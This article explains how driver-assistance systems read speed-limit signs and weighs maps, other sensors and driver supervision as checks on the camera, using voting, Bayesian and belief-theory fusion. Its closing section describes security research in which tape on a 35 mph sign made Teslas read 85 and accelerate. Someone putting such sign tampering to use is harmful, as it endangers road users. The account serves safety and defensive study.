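# Whether camera-based traffic-sign recognition in driver assistance should be backed by maps, other sensors and driver supervision

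## How a car works out the speed limit

Traffic-sign recognition is software that finds and reads road signs in a camera image. It is a form of driver assistance, which helps the driver but leaves them responsible for the car, and its main job is to establish the speed limit. In the usual layout, a camera on the windscreen near the inside mirror scans the road ahead, and the result appears in the instrument cluster, on the central screen or in a head-up display (Menon, 2026, *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*). *Traffic Signs Detection and Recognition System using Deep Learning* (2020) reports that research began under PROMETHEUS, a European programme that received money from carmakers such as Mercedes-Benz.

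Today the technique is part of intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which EU law requires in new cars. ISA tells the driver the limit in force, and warns the driver or slows the car when the driver exceeds it. Most ISA systems also use a digital map that stores the limit for each stretch of road. Companies with a commercial interest in the question disagree about whether the map is needed. Mobileye (2023), a supplier of camera chips and software, sells a version that works without a third-party map. Demuynck (2020), writing for the map company TomTom, argues in *Driving safely with ADAS map speed limits* that map content is essential.

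### The camera route

The first step is detection, in which the software searches each frame for regions that might contain a sign. Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm, note that a sign 200 metres ahead can fill as little as ten by ten pixels. Early systems looked for the colours and outlines typical of signs. Bargeton, Moutarde and colleagues (2010), in *Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography*, searched greyscale images for shape alone, which works better than colour in the dark.

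Current detectors are neural networks whose performance depends heavily on which roads appear in their training images. Lazar and colleagues trained one on data from 14 European countries and measured its average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when a detector finds more signs, makes fewer false detections and draws a tighter box around each sign. It scored 0.55 on data from the same source and 0.38 on Qualcomm's collection from more than 60 countries. Further training on that collection raised the second score to 0.65. The sensors were identical, so the drop came from unfamiliar scenes and signs.

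Next the software classifies each region as a known type of sign or rejects it. Many systems compare the whole face of the sign, but Bargeton and colleagues isolated the digits and identified those. Signs with words, such as those setting a limit only in school hours, also need text recognition. A small design change can cause errors at this step. Hana Stolařová, who leads development of the function at the supplier Valeo, gives an example in Auto.cz's *Jak funguje čtení značek v autě* ("How sign reading works in a car"). Sweden redrew the running children on a warning sign, and the software misclassified them as the roadworks symbol until developers added the new picture to its database.

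A single frame is weak evidence, so the software follows each candidate over several frames, usually four according to *Traffic Signs Detection and Recognition System using Deep Learning*. The common tool is a Kalman filter, which predicts where the sign should be in the next frame and then corrects the prediction with what the camera records. Signs are hard to predict because they move slowly in the image at first, then grow and move quickly towards the edge as the car gets close. Lazar and colleagues therefore included acceleration, and the rate at which it changes, in the prediction. On a deliberately difficult set of drives, their detector working frame by frame found 73% of the labelled signs, and 66% of its detections were correct. Tracking raised these figures to 74% and 71%, so it helped mainly by reducing false detections.

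A sign may be read correctly but not apply to the car. Toyota's *Road Sign Assist (RSA)* manual lists signs on a frontage road, signs in an adjacent lane just before a merge, signs for trucks, and stickers on the vehicle ahead. Lazar and colleagues filter out such signs in stages. They first discard signs that are away from the drivable area, more than 100 metres off (about 3.3 seconds at 108 km/h), or facing the other way. A classifier then checks whether the instruction applies to the car's path. The outline of the drivable area comes from map data, so their camera-based filtering depends on a map.

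Exit lanes are a common source of error because a car staying on the motorway may pass a 50 sign that applies only to the slip road. Bargeton and colleagues' software looked for the small arrow plate beneath such signs. When it found one, it applied the 50 limit only if it then detected from the lane markings that the car had moved into the exit lane.

A sign is in view for seconds, but its limit may apply for kilometres, so the car has to hold the value, and the rules for dropping it are rough. Toyota's display ends after a certain distance without a new sign, or when the system judges that the car has turned onto another road. On the MX-30, according to Mazda's *Traffic Sign Display Indication*, the display also ends once the car has travelled some distance at well above the limit shown. This is in effect a plausibility check that uses the driver's speed as evidence that the reading is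 wrong, but it also clears the display when the driver is simply speeding. A junction ends a posted limit in Czechia but not in Germany or Austria, and Auto.cz reports that carmakers do not ask suppliers to take junctions from the map, so Czech drivers get warnings about limits that have already lapsed.

Some speed limits are implicit, which means they follow from the type of road or a town-entry sign rather than a posted number. BMW tells i7 owners that, without a navigation system, the car shows only signs with a number and misses limits that begin at a town boundary or a motorway sign. Mobileye tries to detect implicit limits with cameras, by reading town names and classifying the type of road from its surroundings.

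### The map route

A car can look up the speed limit in a map without seeing the sign. A satellite receiver gives the car's position, and software matches it to a road segment and takes the limit stored for that segment as the candidate value. According to Demuynck, TomTom's map stores limits by road segment and vehicle type, and includes implicit limits and limits that depend on weather or time of day as well as posted ones. A map also covers road beyond the camera's range, so a truck can start slowing before it reaches a lower limit.

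A typical matching failure is to pick the wrong road when a motorway and a local street run closer together than the error in the car's position. According to the *Speed Assist* page in a 2018 Tesla Model 3 manual, the system can treat a car on a surface street as being on a nearby freeway and return the freeway's limit.

Speed limits stored in a map also go out of date. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets the technical rules for ISA, requires manufacturers to offer map updates at least once a year, free for seven years. Bosch's commercial service, *Connected speed limit information*, updates continuously. Bargeton and colleagues pointed out that a static map cannot contain the temporary limit at roadworks or the changing number on an electronic sign. A camera is the natural source for those limits.

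A crowd-sourced map is built from the camera readings of many ordinary cars. Each car recognises signs with its camera, attaches its position to them and sends short reports to the map company. The company's software groups reports from the same spot, averages out the position errors and enters a sign once enough reports match. If later cars report a different number, or none, the software changes the entry and sends the revised map back to the fleet. Mobileye (2022) offers its Road Experience Management maps as "additional redundancy" for its camera product, meaning a second, independent way to get a result in case the first is wrong. Electrek, a news site on electric cars, inferred from an early Model S manual that Tesla was pooling owners' sign readings in a similar way. Such a map can be more up to date than one made by survey vehicles. It is less clear how independent the map is of the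 camera, since its entries come from the same kind of software that it is supposed to check.

A car that uses both a camera and a map needs sensor fusion, which combines several sources into one estimate, and a rule for choosing between the two when they disagree. Stolařová told Auto.cz that the carmaker decides which source gets more weight. The prototype of Bargeton and colleagues used the camera's value while it was recent, then switched to the map's value if no nearby road had a different limit. In their test drives, the camera and map once agreed on the wrong limit. The car was on an exit lane with a limit of 50, but the camera detected an 80 sign meant for other lanes, and the map also gave 80 because of an error in positioning or matching. The prototype stayed at 50 because a separate rule blocked any increase while the car was on the exit lane.

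### Display, warning and control

How much a wrong speed limit reading matters depends on what the car does with it. The European Commission defines separate functions for informing drivers, warning them and controlling speed.

When a display shows the wrong limit, the driver can disregard it. Auto.cz gives the example of a car that still shows 90 inside a town, where a driver who follows the display is still liable. The regulation requires manuals to explain that responsibility. When the system has no reading and displays an assumed limit, it must show a question mark beside the number.

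An audible warning is harder to ignore. Under the EU rules, a system that has one must sound it after six seconds at just above the limit it has determined, or after three seconds at 130% of that limit. The sound may last no more than five seconds, to avoid annoying the driver. If the system reads the limit too low, the warning sounds for someone who is driving legally. Mobileye says false alerts may lead drivers to ignore later ones or switch the system off. If the system reads the limit too high, a driver can speed without being warned.

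A car can control its speed in two ways. A limiter caps the speed while the driver keeps a foot on the accelerator. It cuts engine power, may brake a passenger car at up to 3 metres per second squared, and must let the driver override it by pressing the pedal harder. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed, and a distance to the vehicle ahead, with the driver's foot off the pedal. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, uses the term intelligent adaptive cruise control when the set speed comes from the speed-limit function "with or without driver confirmation". Confirmation makes a large difference because the driver must approve the reading before the car changes speed.

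When a car uses the detected limit to control its speed, an error can affect other traffic. A car travelling at 120 km/h that wrongly applied a slip road's 50 km/h limit would slow to 50 km/h in about six and a half seconds at the limiter's maximum braking. Mobileye names rear-end collisions as the danger. If the detected limit is too high, cruise control can accelerate past the legal limit. Many cars combine cruise control with automatic steering. In this partial automation, Level 2 on the scale of the engineering body SAE, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must watch the road. A wrong limit then takes effect unless the driver notices it and steps in.

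### What other sensors add

Many cars have radar, and a few have lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Radar uses radio waves to measure the distance and relative speed of objects, and a metal sign reflects those waves in much the same way whether it is painted with 30 or 80.

Lidar is more useful, because signs have a retroreflective coating that sends light straight back to its source, which makes them show up as unusually bright returns. Lazar and colleagues use this brightness, together with the measured depth, to help find signs at long range and in poor light. Brightness also distinguishes the front of a sign from its back. Lidar is less help with reading the number, because beyond 100 metres even several scans added together put only a handful of points on a sign. Lazar and colleagues' system uses patches cut from the camera image to judge whether the sign's face is legible.

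Lidar could in principle read the number on a sign if the scan were dense enough and at short range, because black digits return less laser light than the coating around them, but ordinary lidar processing is not designed to do this. A car could also receive the limit by radio. The EU definition of a speed-limit system allows signals from roadside infrastructure, and the test rules allow for real-time information from other vehicles. Signals from within the car help determine whether a sign applies. *Traffic Sign Recognition and fusion with navigation* describes a system that uses current speed, turn indicators and steering angle, and according to Mazda's *Traffic Sign Display Indication*, the CX-9 shows a bad-weather limit only while the wipers are running.

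A map is therefore the practical second source for the speed limit. Radar and lidar can at most confirm that a physical object stands where the camera reports a sign. This can help expose an image with no physical sign behind it, but not a real sign whose digits the software misreads. It also might not expose a sticker, which can be on a solid object. During Auto.cz's test drive with Valeo, the system read 100 from the side of a bus at a stop, where radar or lidar could have confirmed a solid object.

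### Two meanings of "vision-only"

In arguments about driverless cars, "vision-only" usually means without radar or lidar. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* page, for instance, describes one development car that drives on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar alone. For speed limits, the phrase can mean without third-party map or GPS data, as it did when Mobileye announced a "vision-only" intelligent speed assistance (ISA) system.

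A car described as vision-only because it has no radar or lidar can still use a map. Tesla's recent Model Y has neither sensor, but Tesla's *Intelligent Speed Assist* page for European cars lists outdated map data as a cause of wrong limits and describes conditional limits that come from the map. A car may also have radar for its cruise control but take the speed limit from the camera alone. For speed limits, a system is camera-only if it works from camera images without map or satellite-position data, whatever other sensors the car has.

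### The question and the candidate safeguards

The dispute is over whether driver assistance that reads the speed limit with a single forward camera may display the limit, warn the driver or set the car's speed based on that reading alone, or whether something else should check the reading first.

Four safeguards could back up the camera. A map can provide a second value for the speed limit, and other sensors can provide evidence that a physical sign is there. A plausibility check needs no second source because it uses rules about which limits can exist. Auto.cz's staff have seen cars in Czechia display 140 and even 200 km/h, which such a check should have rejected. But the rules can become outdated. When a Czech motorway received a limit of 150 km/h, a new Fiat Panda and a new Audi Q7 ignored the signs because their data dated from when the legal maximum was 130. The fourth safeguard is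 the driver, who can look at the same sign and overrule the car if he or she is watching.

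## What theory says a second source can and cannot do

A second source for the speed limit lets a car notice some errors. If the camera reads 50 and the map has 80, at least one of them is wrong, but the car cannot tell which from those two values alone. Fault tolerance, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping systems working acceptably when a part fails, offers a designer three ways to settle such a conflict: add another source, estimate how reliable each value is, or choose a default that does little harm whichever value is wrong.

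### Voting

With three sources, a car can use the answer that at least two agree on. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains this "2-out-of-3" voting in describing how BMW assessed its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks elsewhere. In the paper's simplified example, a camera, a radar and a lidar each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two detect one. A mistake by one sensor alone then cannot make the car stop needlessly or keep it from stopping when it should.

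In the example, the sensors miss a pedestrian zero, one and two times in 1,000 encounters. A sensor with no recorded misses may still miss someone later, so the estimate in effect adds one to each count of misses and two to the number of encounters. That gives miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011,

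or about 1 in 90,000. A team that tested only the complete car would need around 100,000 encounters without a failure to support the same estimate, a hundred times as many. The saving depends on the assumption that the sensors fail independently.

Majority voting works less well for reading speed limits than for detecting pedestrians, where the only answers are yes and no. A speed limit can take more than a dozen values, so three sources can give three different answers. Mobileye raises the same objection to majority voting on driving decisions. It proposes a layered design called Primary, Guardian, Fallback, in which the primary system proposes an action, the guardian checks whether it is acceptable, and the fallback takes over if it is not. For speed limits, the camera could propose a value and a map or a set of rules could accept or reject it. The car would then not need a third reading,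 but it would still need a fallback for when the value is rejected.

### Defaults when the camera and map disagree

Suppose a car leaves a 100 km/h stretch, the camera reads 50 and the map has 80. Keeping the old limit avoids sudden changes caused by a stray sign, but here 100 is the only one of the three values that neither source supports. Conflicts tend to arise where the limit changes, and the old limit is least likely to be right there.

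Taking the lower value protects against speeding, because the result is too high only if both sources are too high, but it is too low if either source is too low. If each source is independently too low 2% of the time, the lower of the two is too low about 4% of the time. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* (2025), Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, described the same problem for braking, where unnecessary braking becomes three times as likely if any one of three sensors can trigger the brakes.

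The car can also show nothing, which avoids false information and leaves the driver to read the sign. But the display would go blank mostly at roadworks and junctions, where the limit is hardest to follow. Cruise control also has to hold some speed, so it would keep the old set speed unless the car handed control back to the driver.

The car can ask the driver, who may have seen the sign. But this demands attention just as the road is changing, and it fails if the driver missed the sign too. A driver who confirms whatever the car proposes adds no independent evidence. The defaults can differ by function. For example, a car could display the lower limit at once but wait for confirmation before cruise control changes speed.

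### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A fail-safe design moves to a harmless state when it detects a failure. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) defines fail-safe ability in a driverless car as the ability to come to a safe stop when the car's main functions fail and there is no backup driver. A fail-operational design keeps providing the function after a failure. If snow covers the camera, a fail-safe speed-limit display goes blank, while a fail-operational one shows the speed limit from the map.

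Electronics360's *System redundancy in self-driving cars* (2021) links the need for both kinds of design to the higher levels of automation, where eventually there is no driver to take over. In driver assistance, a blank display is usually acceptable because the driver can read the signs, so a car does not need a map just to keep the display running.

The better reason to have a map is that it can expose errors the car would not otherwise detect. Software can recognise a covered lens, but a misread sign produces a reading that looks normal, often with a high confidence score. Neither a fail-safe nor a fail-operational design can respond to a failure it has not detected.

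### Why a misread sign is usually not a fault

Two international standards cover different ways a car's electronics can become dangerous. ISO 26262 covers faults in hardware and software that make the car depart from its specification, such as a dead image sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though every part works as designed, because perception or decision-making is not good enough for the situation. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement to detect pedestrians within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre. No current perception system can meet this requirement every time, and intensive testing will always find violations.

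A misread sign usually falls under ISO 21448. The camera and processor work correctly, but the classifier picks the wrong number because of low sun, dirt or an unfamiliar typeface. A second identical camera protects against camera failure, but if both cameras feed the same classifier, they will probably produce the same misreading. Protection against misreadings needs a source that works differently. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2019), a survey, uses the term "diverse redundancy" for this.

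Werling and colleagues argue that for driver assistance, the driver makes both standards easier to meet. Their example is lane keeping. A violent steering movement could overwhelm even a driver with both hands on the wheel, so a simple, very reliable mechanism has to limit the steering force. The driver can probably correct a gentle drift out of the lane, so the developer can accept a rate of such drifts, for example one in 1,000 hours, and show in road tests that the system meets it.

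The EU's rules for speed limiters work in a similar way. They cap the limiter's braking and require that the driver be able to override it, which limits the harm from a wrong reading without making the reading more accurate. This is probably the best theoretical argument for letting a camera work without a map, but it depends on drivers noticing the error in time.

ISO 26262 also restricts what a developer can claim for a second source. The standard grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. A developer may split a requirement between two redundant channels and build each to a lower grade, but the channels must be independent. A lower grade allows more faults, and the second channel makes up for this only if faults rarely occur in both at once. Werling and colleagues point out that each channel must also meet the original requirement by itself.

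A camera and a map would be unlikely to pass that test. If the requirement is to determine the speed limit in force, the camera fails where no sign shows a number, and the map fails at new roadworks. The developer could not use the map to justify a lower grade for the camera, even though the two together work better than either alone. Werling and colleagues regard this as a limitation of the standard. In BMW's design, voting prevents a fault in one channel from affecting the car, but every channel must keep its original grade.

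### Errors with a shared cause

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes two supposedly independent sources wrong at the same time. Suppose a camera and a map each give the wrong limit 2% of the time (an invented figure). If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004). The table shows how often both are wrong when some of each source's errors come from a shared cause.

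| Share of each source's errors with a common cause | Both sources wrong | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04% | 1 time |
| 1% | 0.06% | 1.5 times |
| 10% | 0.23% | 6 times |
| 50% | 1.0% | 25 times |
| All | 2.0% | 50 times |

Once a tenth of the errors have a common cause, there is little point in working on the rest, because eliminating them all would lower the joint error rate only from 0.23% to 0.20%. Errors with a common cause are also harder to catch. Unrelated errors often produce different numbers, which the car can detect, whereas a common cause tends to produce the same wrong number twice. In one exit lane, for example, the neighbouring carriageway caused Bargeton and colleagues' camera and map to both return 80.

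*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), a paper from Mobileye, allows for some dependence between sources. It assumes that for errors A and B in two subsystems,

P(A and B) ≤ c × P(A) × P(B),

where c = 1 covers full independence and a larger c allows more overlap. The paper considers three subsystems and a majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p, and raises a false alarm with probability at most p, the combined system makes one of these errors with probability at most 6cp². There are three pairs of subsystems and two types of error, which gives the factor of six. The paper concludes that a developer aiming for one dangerous sensing error in a billion hours needs about 100,000 examples to test each subsystem, instead of a billion to test the whole.

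That conclusion requires c to stay small as the subsystems improve, which is a strong assumption. In the table, c is about 6 when a tenth of the errors have a common cause. Suppose each subsystem errs once in 100,000 hours, and a tenth of its errors still share a cause with another subsystem's. Those two will fail together about once in a million hours, a thousand times the target rate, and c is about 10,000. Meeting the target would require fewer than one error in 10,000 to have a common cause. Testing each subsystem separately cannot show how often they fail together, so the developer also needs evidence of that.

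The Mobileye paper defends its assumption by citing differences between sensors. Radar works in bad weather that affects cameras, but it can react to irrelevant metal objects. In fog, cameras tend to miss objects, while lidar tends to detect objects that are not there.

Werling and colleagues are more cautious. They note that radar and lidar both sometimes struggle to separate a stationary object from its background, and that using different sensor types reduces shared influences but does not remove them. Their framework trains each channel on separately collected data and estimates the remaining dependence between channels. Simulations in *The Safety Shell* (2023) support this concern, since collisions increased when the same weakness affected both channels of a two-channel design. Adding a third channel let the car keep driving more often, although that channel had its own limitations.

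### Maps built from car cameras

A crowd-sourced map is an example of this problem, because its entries come from other cars' camera readings. Mobileye uses its crowd-sourced maps for intelligent speed assistance in SuperVision, its more advanced driver-assistance product. The camera reading and the map value may therefore both come from Mobileye's recognition software.

Pooling readings from many cars removes errors that vary from car to car but preserves errors that the cars have in common. Suppose a map company enters a limit once six out of ten passing cars report it, and each car has a 2% chance of misreading the sign in the same way. If the errors are independent, because glare or a passing truck causes them, the wrong value enters the map about once in 80 million cases. But if something about the sign itself makes each car misread it 90% of the time, the wrong value enters the map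 99.8% of the time. These figures are invented, but the contrast does not depend on their exact values.

A map made before a sign was altered provides some protection. It still holds the value that earlier cars read correctly, so a conflict with the camera is a useful warning. As cars report the wrong value from the altered sign, the software updates the map to match and the warning disappears. Frequent updates therefore shorten the time in which a map can expose a new misreading.

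The map lookup can also depend directly on the camera. Mobileye's 2017 paper proposes using cameras to locate the car precisely on the map, so a dirty lens could degrade both the sign reading and the position estimate. A developer can reduce the overlap by checking the map against road-authority records or readings from another supplier's software.

Average error rates can hide a sign that every car misreads. One such sign hardly changes the average for a fleet, yet every car that passes it gets the speed limit wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, argue that a self-driving system must eliminate unreasonable risk as well as achieve a good average time between failures. Their argument concerns driverless cars, but it also applies to this failure in driver assistance.

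### Mobileye's "True Redundancy"

Mobileye developed a different arrangement, which it calls True Redundancy, for driverless cars. The cameras form one channel and the radar and lidar form another, and each channel builds a full model of the surroundings. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) contrasts this with ordinary sensor fusion, where cameras, radar and lidar complement each other but all feed a single model, so the car has only that model to rely on. Shashua compares Mobileye's design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same moment.

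Mobileye says this design is fail-operational, meaning that if one channel fails, the other can keep the car driving. The company also says that validating each channel takes only tens of thousands of hours of data, whereas a system that fuses its sensors early would need hundreds of millions of hours after every software update.

The smaller number comes from Mobileye's reasoning, in its account of its safety methodology, that the probability of both channels missing an object is the product of their separate probabilities of missing it. This is the case where the channels are independent (c = 1). Mobileye also builds some variety into each channel. For example, the camera channel finds vehicles both by recognising their appearance and by triangulating between several cameras.

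Yoshida (2018), in *Can Mobileye Validate 'True Redundancy'?*, reported on a demonstration in Jerusalem of a car with 12 cameras and no other sensors, and asked how anyone could validate the safety of such vehicles. Such a demonstration shows that the camera channel can drive the car by itself, but not how often a second channel would fail at the same time.

The design also helps little with reading speed limits, which still depends on the camera and the map because the radar and lidar channel does not read the numbers on signs. The 11-camera SuperVision system uses Mobileye's camera channel and maps, so the phrase "True Redundancy" does not imply that a driver-assistance system checks speed signs with a second, independent reader.

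### Weighing the sources with Bayes' rule

A car can do better than a fixed default if it has realistic estimates of how often each source is wrong, which it can combine using Bayes' rule. For each possible speed limit, the car starts with the prior, which is the probability of that limit based on the map alone. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability that the camera would produce its actual reading if the sign showed that limit. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products to get the final probabilities.

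This example uses invented numbers and compares only two speed limits, 35 and 85 mph, ignoring all others. It is modelled on an experiment in which a car read an altered 35 mph sign as 85. Based on the map, the limit is 35 mph with probability 0.95 and 85 mph with probability 0.0005. The camera reports 85, which it does with probability 0.95 if the sign shows 85 and 0.02 if it shows 35.

- For 35 mph: 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019
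- For 85 mph: 0.0005 × 0.95 = 0.000475

The probability that the limit is 35 mph is 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.000475), or about 98%. The car should reject the camera's reading, because a misread sign is much more likely here than an 85 mph limit.

If the camera software uses 0.0001 instead of 0.02 as the chance of misreading 35 as 85, the product for 35 falls to 0.000095 and the probability of 85 rises to about 83%, even though the sign and the map are unchanged. 85 becomes the more probable reading once the stated error rate drops below 0.0005, or one misreading in 2,000. If the true rate is higher than the software assumes, a camera error can therefore override a correct map.

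Reading the same sign in several frames can create this overconfidence. If the software treats two frames as independent evidence, it squares the probabilities. The product for 35 becomes 0.95 × 0.02² = 0.00038, the product for 85 becomes 0.0005 × 0.95² ≈ 0.00045, and 85 wins at about 54%. With four frames, the result for 85 exceeds 99.9%. Extra frames help against a momentary blur, but they add almost nothing when the sign itself is misleading, because an altered digit that causes the first misreading will probably cause the others too.

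The camera's reading should sometimes override the map. At roadworks with a temporary limit of 30 km/h, the map may still show the usual 50. Suppose the prior probability is 0.02 for 30 and 0.95 for 50, and the camera reports 30 with probability 0.95 when the sign is a 30 and 0.001 when it is a 50. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.019 for 30 and 0.00095 for 50, so the probability that the limit is 30 is about 95%.

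If the camera misread 50 as 30 with probability 0.02, the products would be equal and the car could not choose between the two limits. The car therefore needs a realistic error rate for each type of misreading in the conditions at the time. Making the camera less confident about everything would not solve the first problem. Raising the map's prior for 50 would make the car slower to accept genuine temporary limits.

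Multiplying the prior by the likelihood also assumes that the map value carries no extra information about how the camera will read the sign. This is reasonable for a map based on official records, but less so for a crowd-sourced map, where a wrong entry may exist because similar cameras misread the same sign. In that case, the calculation treats one error as two independent pieces of evidence.

### Early Bayesian fusion and plausibility checks

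In 2008, *Multi-modal Speed Limit Assistants*, by Bahlmann, Pellkofer and colleagues, described a system from Siemens and the supplier VDO that used Bayes' rule to combine camera and map data on German speed signs. The system needed a probability for every combination of 29 sign types, six road types (one of them "unknown") and 16 possible map entries, or 2,784 values in all. Measuring those values would have taken hundreds of thousands of labelled road segments, so the team set them using traffic rules and judgement. The team gave a weight of 1 to a sign that matched the map, 0.7 to any other permitted sign, and zero to a sign that the rules excluded.

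The paper demonstrates the method on one 80 km/h sign with its digits unusually far off-centre. The camera software gave 60 a score of 0.50 and 80 a score of 0.45, so it chose the wrong number. The map listed the road as a motorway with a limit of 80. After weighting, 80 kept its score of 0.45 and 60 fell to 0.50 × 0.7 = 0.35, which corrected the error. This one example doesn't show how often the method helps, and Bahlmann and colleagues left measuring the error rate to future work. They described their choice of weights as rather ad hoc.

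A weight of 0.7 favours the map only mildly. The system can still choose a lower limit than the map's if the camera's score for that limit is more than about 1.43 times its score for the map's value. This suits roadworks, where the map is often wrong and the camera right.

A weight of zero is much stronger because it excludes a limit entirely, which turns the formula into a plausibility check. Bahlmann and colleagues excluded limits below 60 on motorways and above 60 on urban roads, which would stop the system from confusing 40 with 90 in a city. They also excluded any limit higher than the map's, because they expected the real limit to differ from the map only at roadworks, under electronic signs or where the map has no data. That rule would reject an 85 reading on a road with a mapped limit of 35, however high the camera's confidence score.

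The weakness of a zero probability is that no amount of evidence can overcome it. If a road authority raises a limit from 80 to 100 and the map is out of date, the system will reject the new sign every time. It would also reject a genuine 40 sign at motorway roadworks. The Czech cars that ignored a new 150 km/h limit show that a rule can remain in use after the law behind it has changed. A very small probability, such as the 0.0005 in the worked example, lets the system accept a surprising sign that is correct, but also a misreading by an overconfident camera. The choice between zero and a small number therefore depends on how well the developer knows the camera's errors. Zero is easiest to defend for values that the law does not allow on any road, as long as someone keeps the list of those values up to date.

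The camera reads a sign before the car reaches the stretch of road it applies to, so the map value for the car's current position may still be the previous limit. Bahlmann and colleagues suggested waiting a few seconds or looking up the next segment in advance. Looking ahead is uncertain at a fork because the software may be unable to predict which road the driver will take.

### How belief theory represents conflict

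Bayes' rule needs a probability for every speed limit, even when a source has little information. A map with no data on a road may have to give all limits equal probability, which looks the same as real evidence that they are equally likely. Belief theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, lets a source leave part of its belief uncommitted.

Each source divides a total of 1, called mass, among statements about the speed limit. A statement can name a single limit or cover every possible limit, and mass on a statement that covers every limit represents ignorance. To combine two sources, the software multiplies each mass from one by each mass from the other. It assigns each product to what the two statements have in common, or counts it as conflict if they contradict each other. The software then removes the conflict and scales up the remaining masses so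 that they again add to 1.

Suppose 0.8 of the camera's evidence supports a speed limit of 110 and 0.2 is uncommitted, while 0.5 of the map's evidence supports 50 and 0.5 is uncommitted. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.5 gives 0.4, the conflict between the two sources. Of the remaining 0.6, 0.4 supports 110, 0.1 supports 50 and 0.1 is uncommitted. Dividing each by 0.6 gives about 67% for 110, 17% for 50 and 17% uncommitted. The result favors 110 because more of the map's evidence was uncommitted, and the conflict of 0.4 can serve as a warning.

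Lauffenburger, Bradai and colleagues, in *Navigation and Speed Signs Recognition Fusion for Enhanced Vehicle Location*, tested this approach in 2008 on a Valeo demonstration car. They based the navigation system's mass on six criteria, including the quality of the position fix, the type of road and whether route guidance was on. They based the camera's mass on the confidence score of its sign recognition. For the camera, the mass assigned to ignorance grew with time, so an old reading gradually lost weight instead of staying fully valid until a cut-off.

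Lauffenburger and colleagues describe a motorway case in which the camera correctly read 110, but the navigation system returned 50 because its database marked the area as urban. The camera's belief in 110 was 0.81, with 0.10 for ignorance. The navigation system's belief in 50 was 0.50, with 0.35 for ignorance. They calculated an initial conflict of 0.855. After combination, the belief in 110 was 0.72, above their decision threshold of 0.6, so the system chose the correct limit. Such a threshold also provides a principled basis for showing no limit when none has enough support.

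The conflict figure fell to 0.30 after combination, which Lauffenburger and colleagues present as a benefit of fusion. The drop is weak evidence of a benefit, because the map and camera still disagreed about the road. The scaling step can give absurd results when the sources assign no belief to "unknown". Suppose a camera assigns 0.99 to 110 and 0.01 to 90, while a map assigns 0.99 to 50 and 0.01 to 90. The only value they share is 90, so scaling gives it all the belief, although each source gave it only 0.01. A sensible system would check the conflict before scaling and decline to choose a value if the conflict was too high.

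A related project from 2009, *Traffic Sign Recognition and fusion with navigation for reliable determination*, used belief theory in a broader system that also recognized electronic signs, end-of-limit signs and the small plates that restrict a sign to certain lanes or vehicles. The team tested the parts on recorded video and in real time on the road. Better sign recognition prevents some conflicts between the camera and the map, since a camera system that can read a "trucks only" plate needs less correction from the map.

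### Recent fusion research

Recent work on redundancy concentrates on automated driving, where the same problems arise with more sensors and models. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes running several different AI models for perception and comparing their outputs before fusion. A voter excludes any model that deviates strongly from the others, so its error does not affect the combined result as it would if every source were averaged or blended. A separate path with simpler, non-AI algorithms serves as a fallback. The voter needs enough models to identify the outlier, and with only a camera and a map it would have just two conflicting values. If most of the models made the same mistake, it might also exclude the one that was right.

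The rule for switching between sources can also be at fault. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, notes that voting and handover between redundant systems add complexity and new ways to fail, and that research on algorithms tends to neglect these problems. In a speed-limit system, a badly designed rule could replace a correct camera reading with an outdated map value, or switch back and forth between the two. A developer who adds a map therefore has to test the combined output on the road, including in places where the camera alone would have been right.

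## Experiments with altered, damaged and projected signs

Combining a camera with a map works best when the developer knows how often and in what way the camera misreads signs. Researchers can look for these errors by altering a sign and driving a car past it. They have changed digits so that the software reads another number, and added printed patterns that keep it from finding a sign. They have also used posters and projectors to make it report a sign where there is none. Many of these are adversarial attacks, in which a researcher computes a pattern that makes a neural network give a wrong answer while a person notices little wrong. The type of change matters because a map, a laser scanner and a driver each catch different errors.

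### Tape on a 35 mph sign

The best-known experiment is in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), by the security company McAfee. The 18-month project began with a webcam and ended with two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, both of which had a Mobileye camera with the EyeQ3 chip. In the laboratory, randomly placed stickers had little effect on the team's own classifier, but stickers in computed positions made it read a 35 mph sign as 45 mph. In tests with the Teslas, stickers on a 35 mph sign made the cars read it as 85 mph.

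The team then removed stickers to find when the misreading stopped. The misreading persisted with only a single strip of black tape, about two inches long, on the digit 3. According to McAfee, many people who saw the sign did not notice the change.

The misread limit could also affect cruise control, because tapping the cruise lever twice on these cars set the speed to the limit the car had determined. With 85 on the display, the car began to accelerate towards 85, and the researchers braked well before it reached that speed. Stumpf (2020), in *Here’s What’s Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, notes that the published video ends at 50 mph. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* presents the difference between the two limits as the increase in speed, which does not match McAfee's account.

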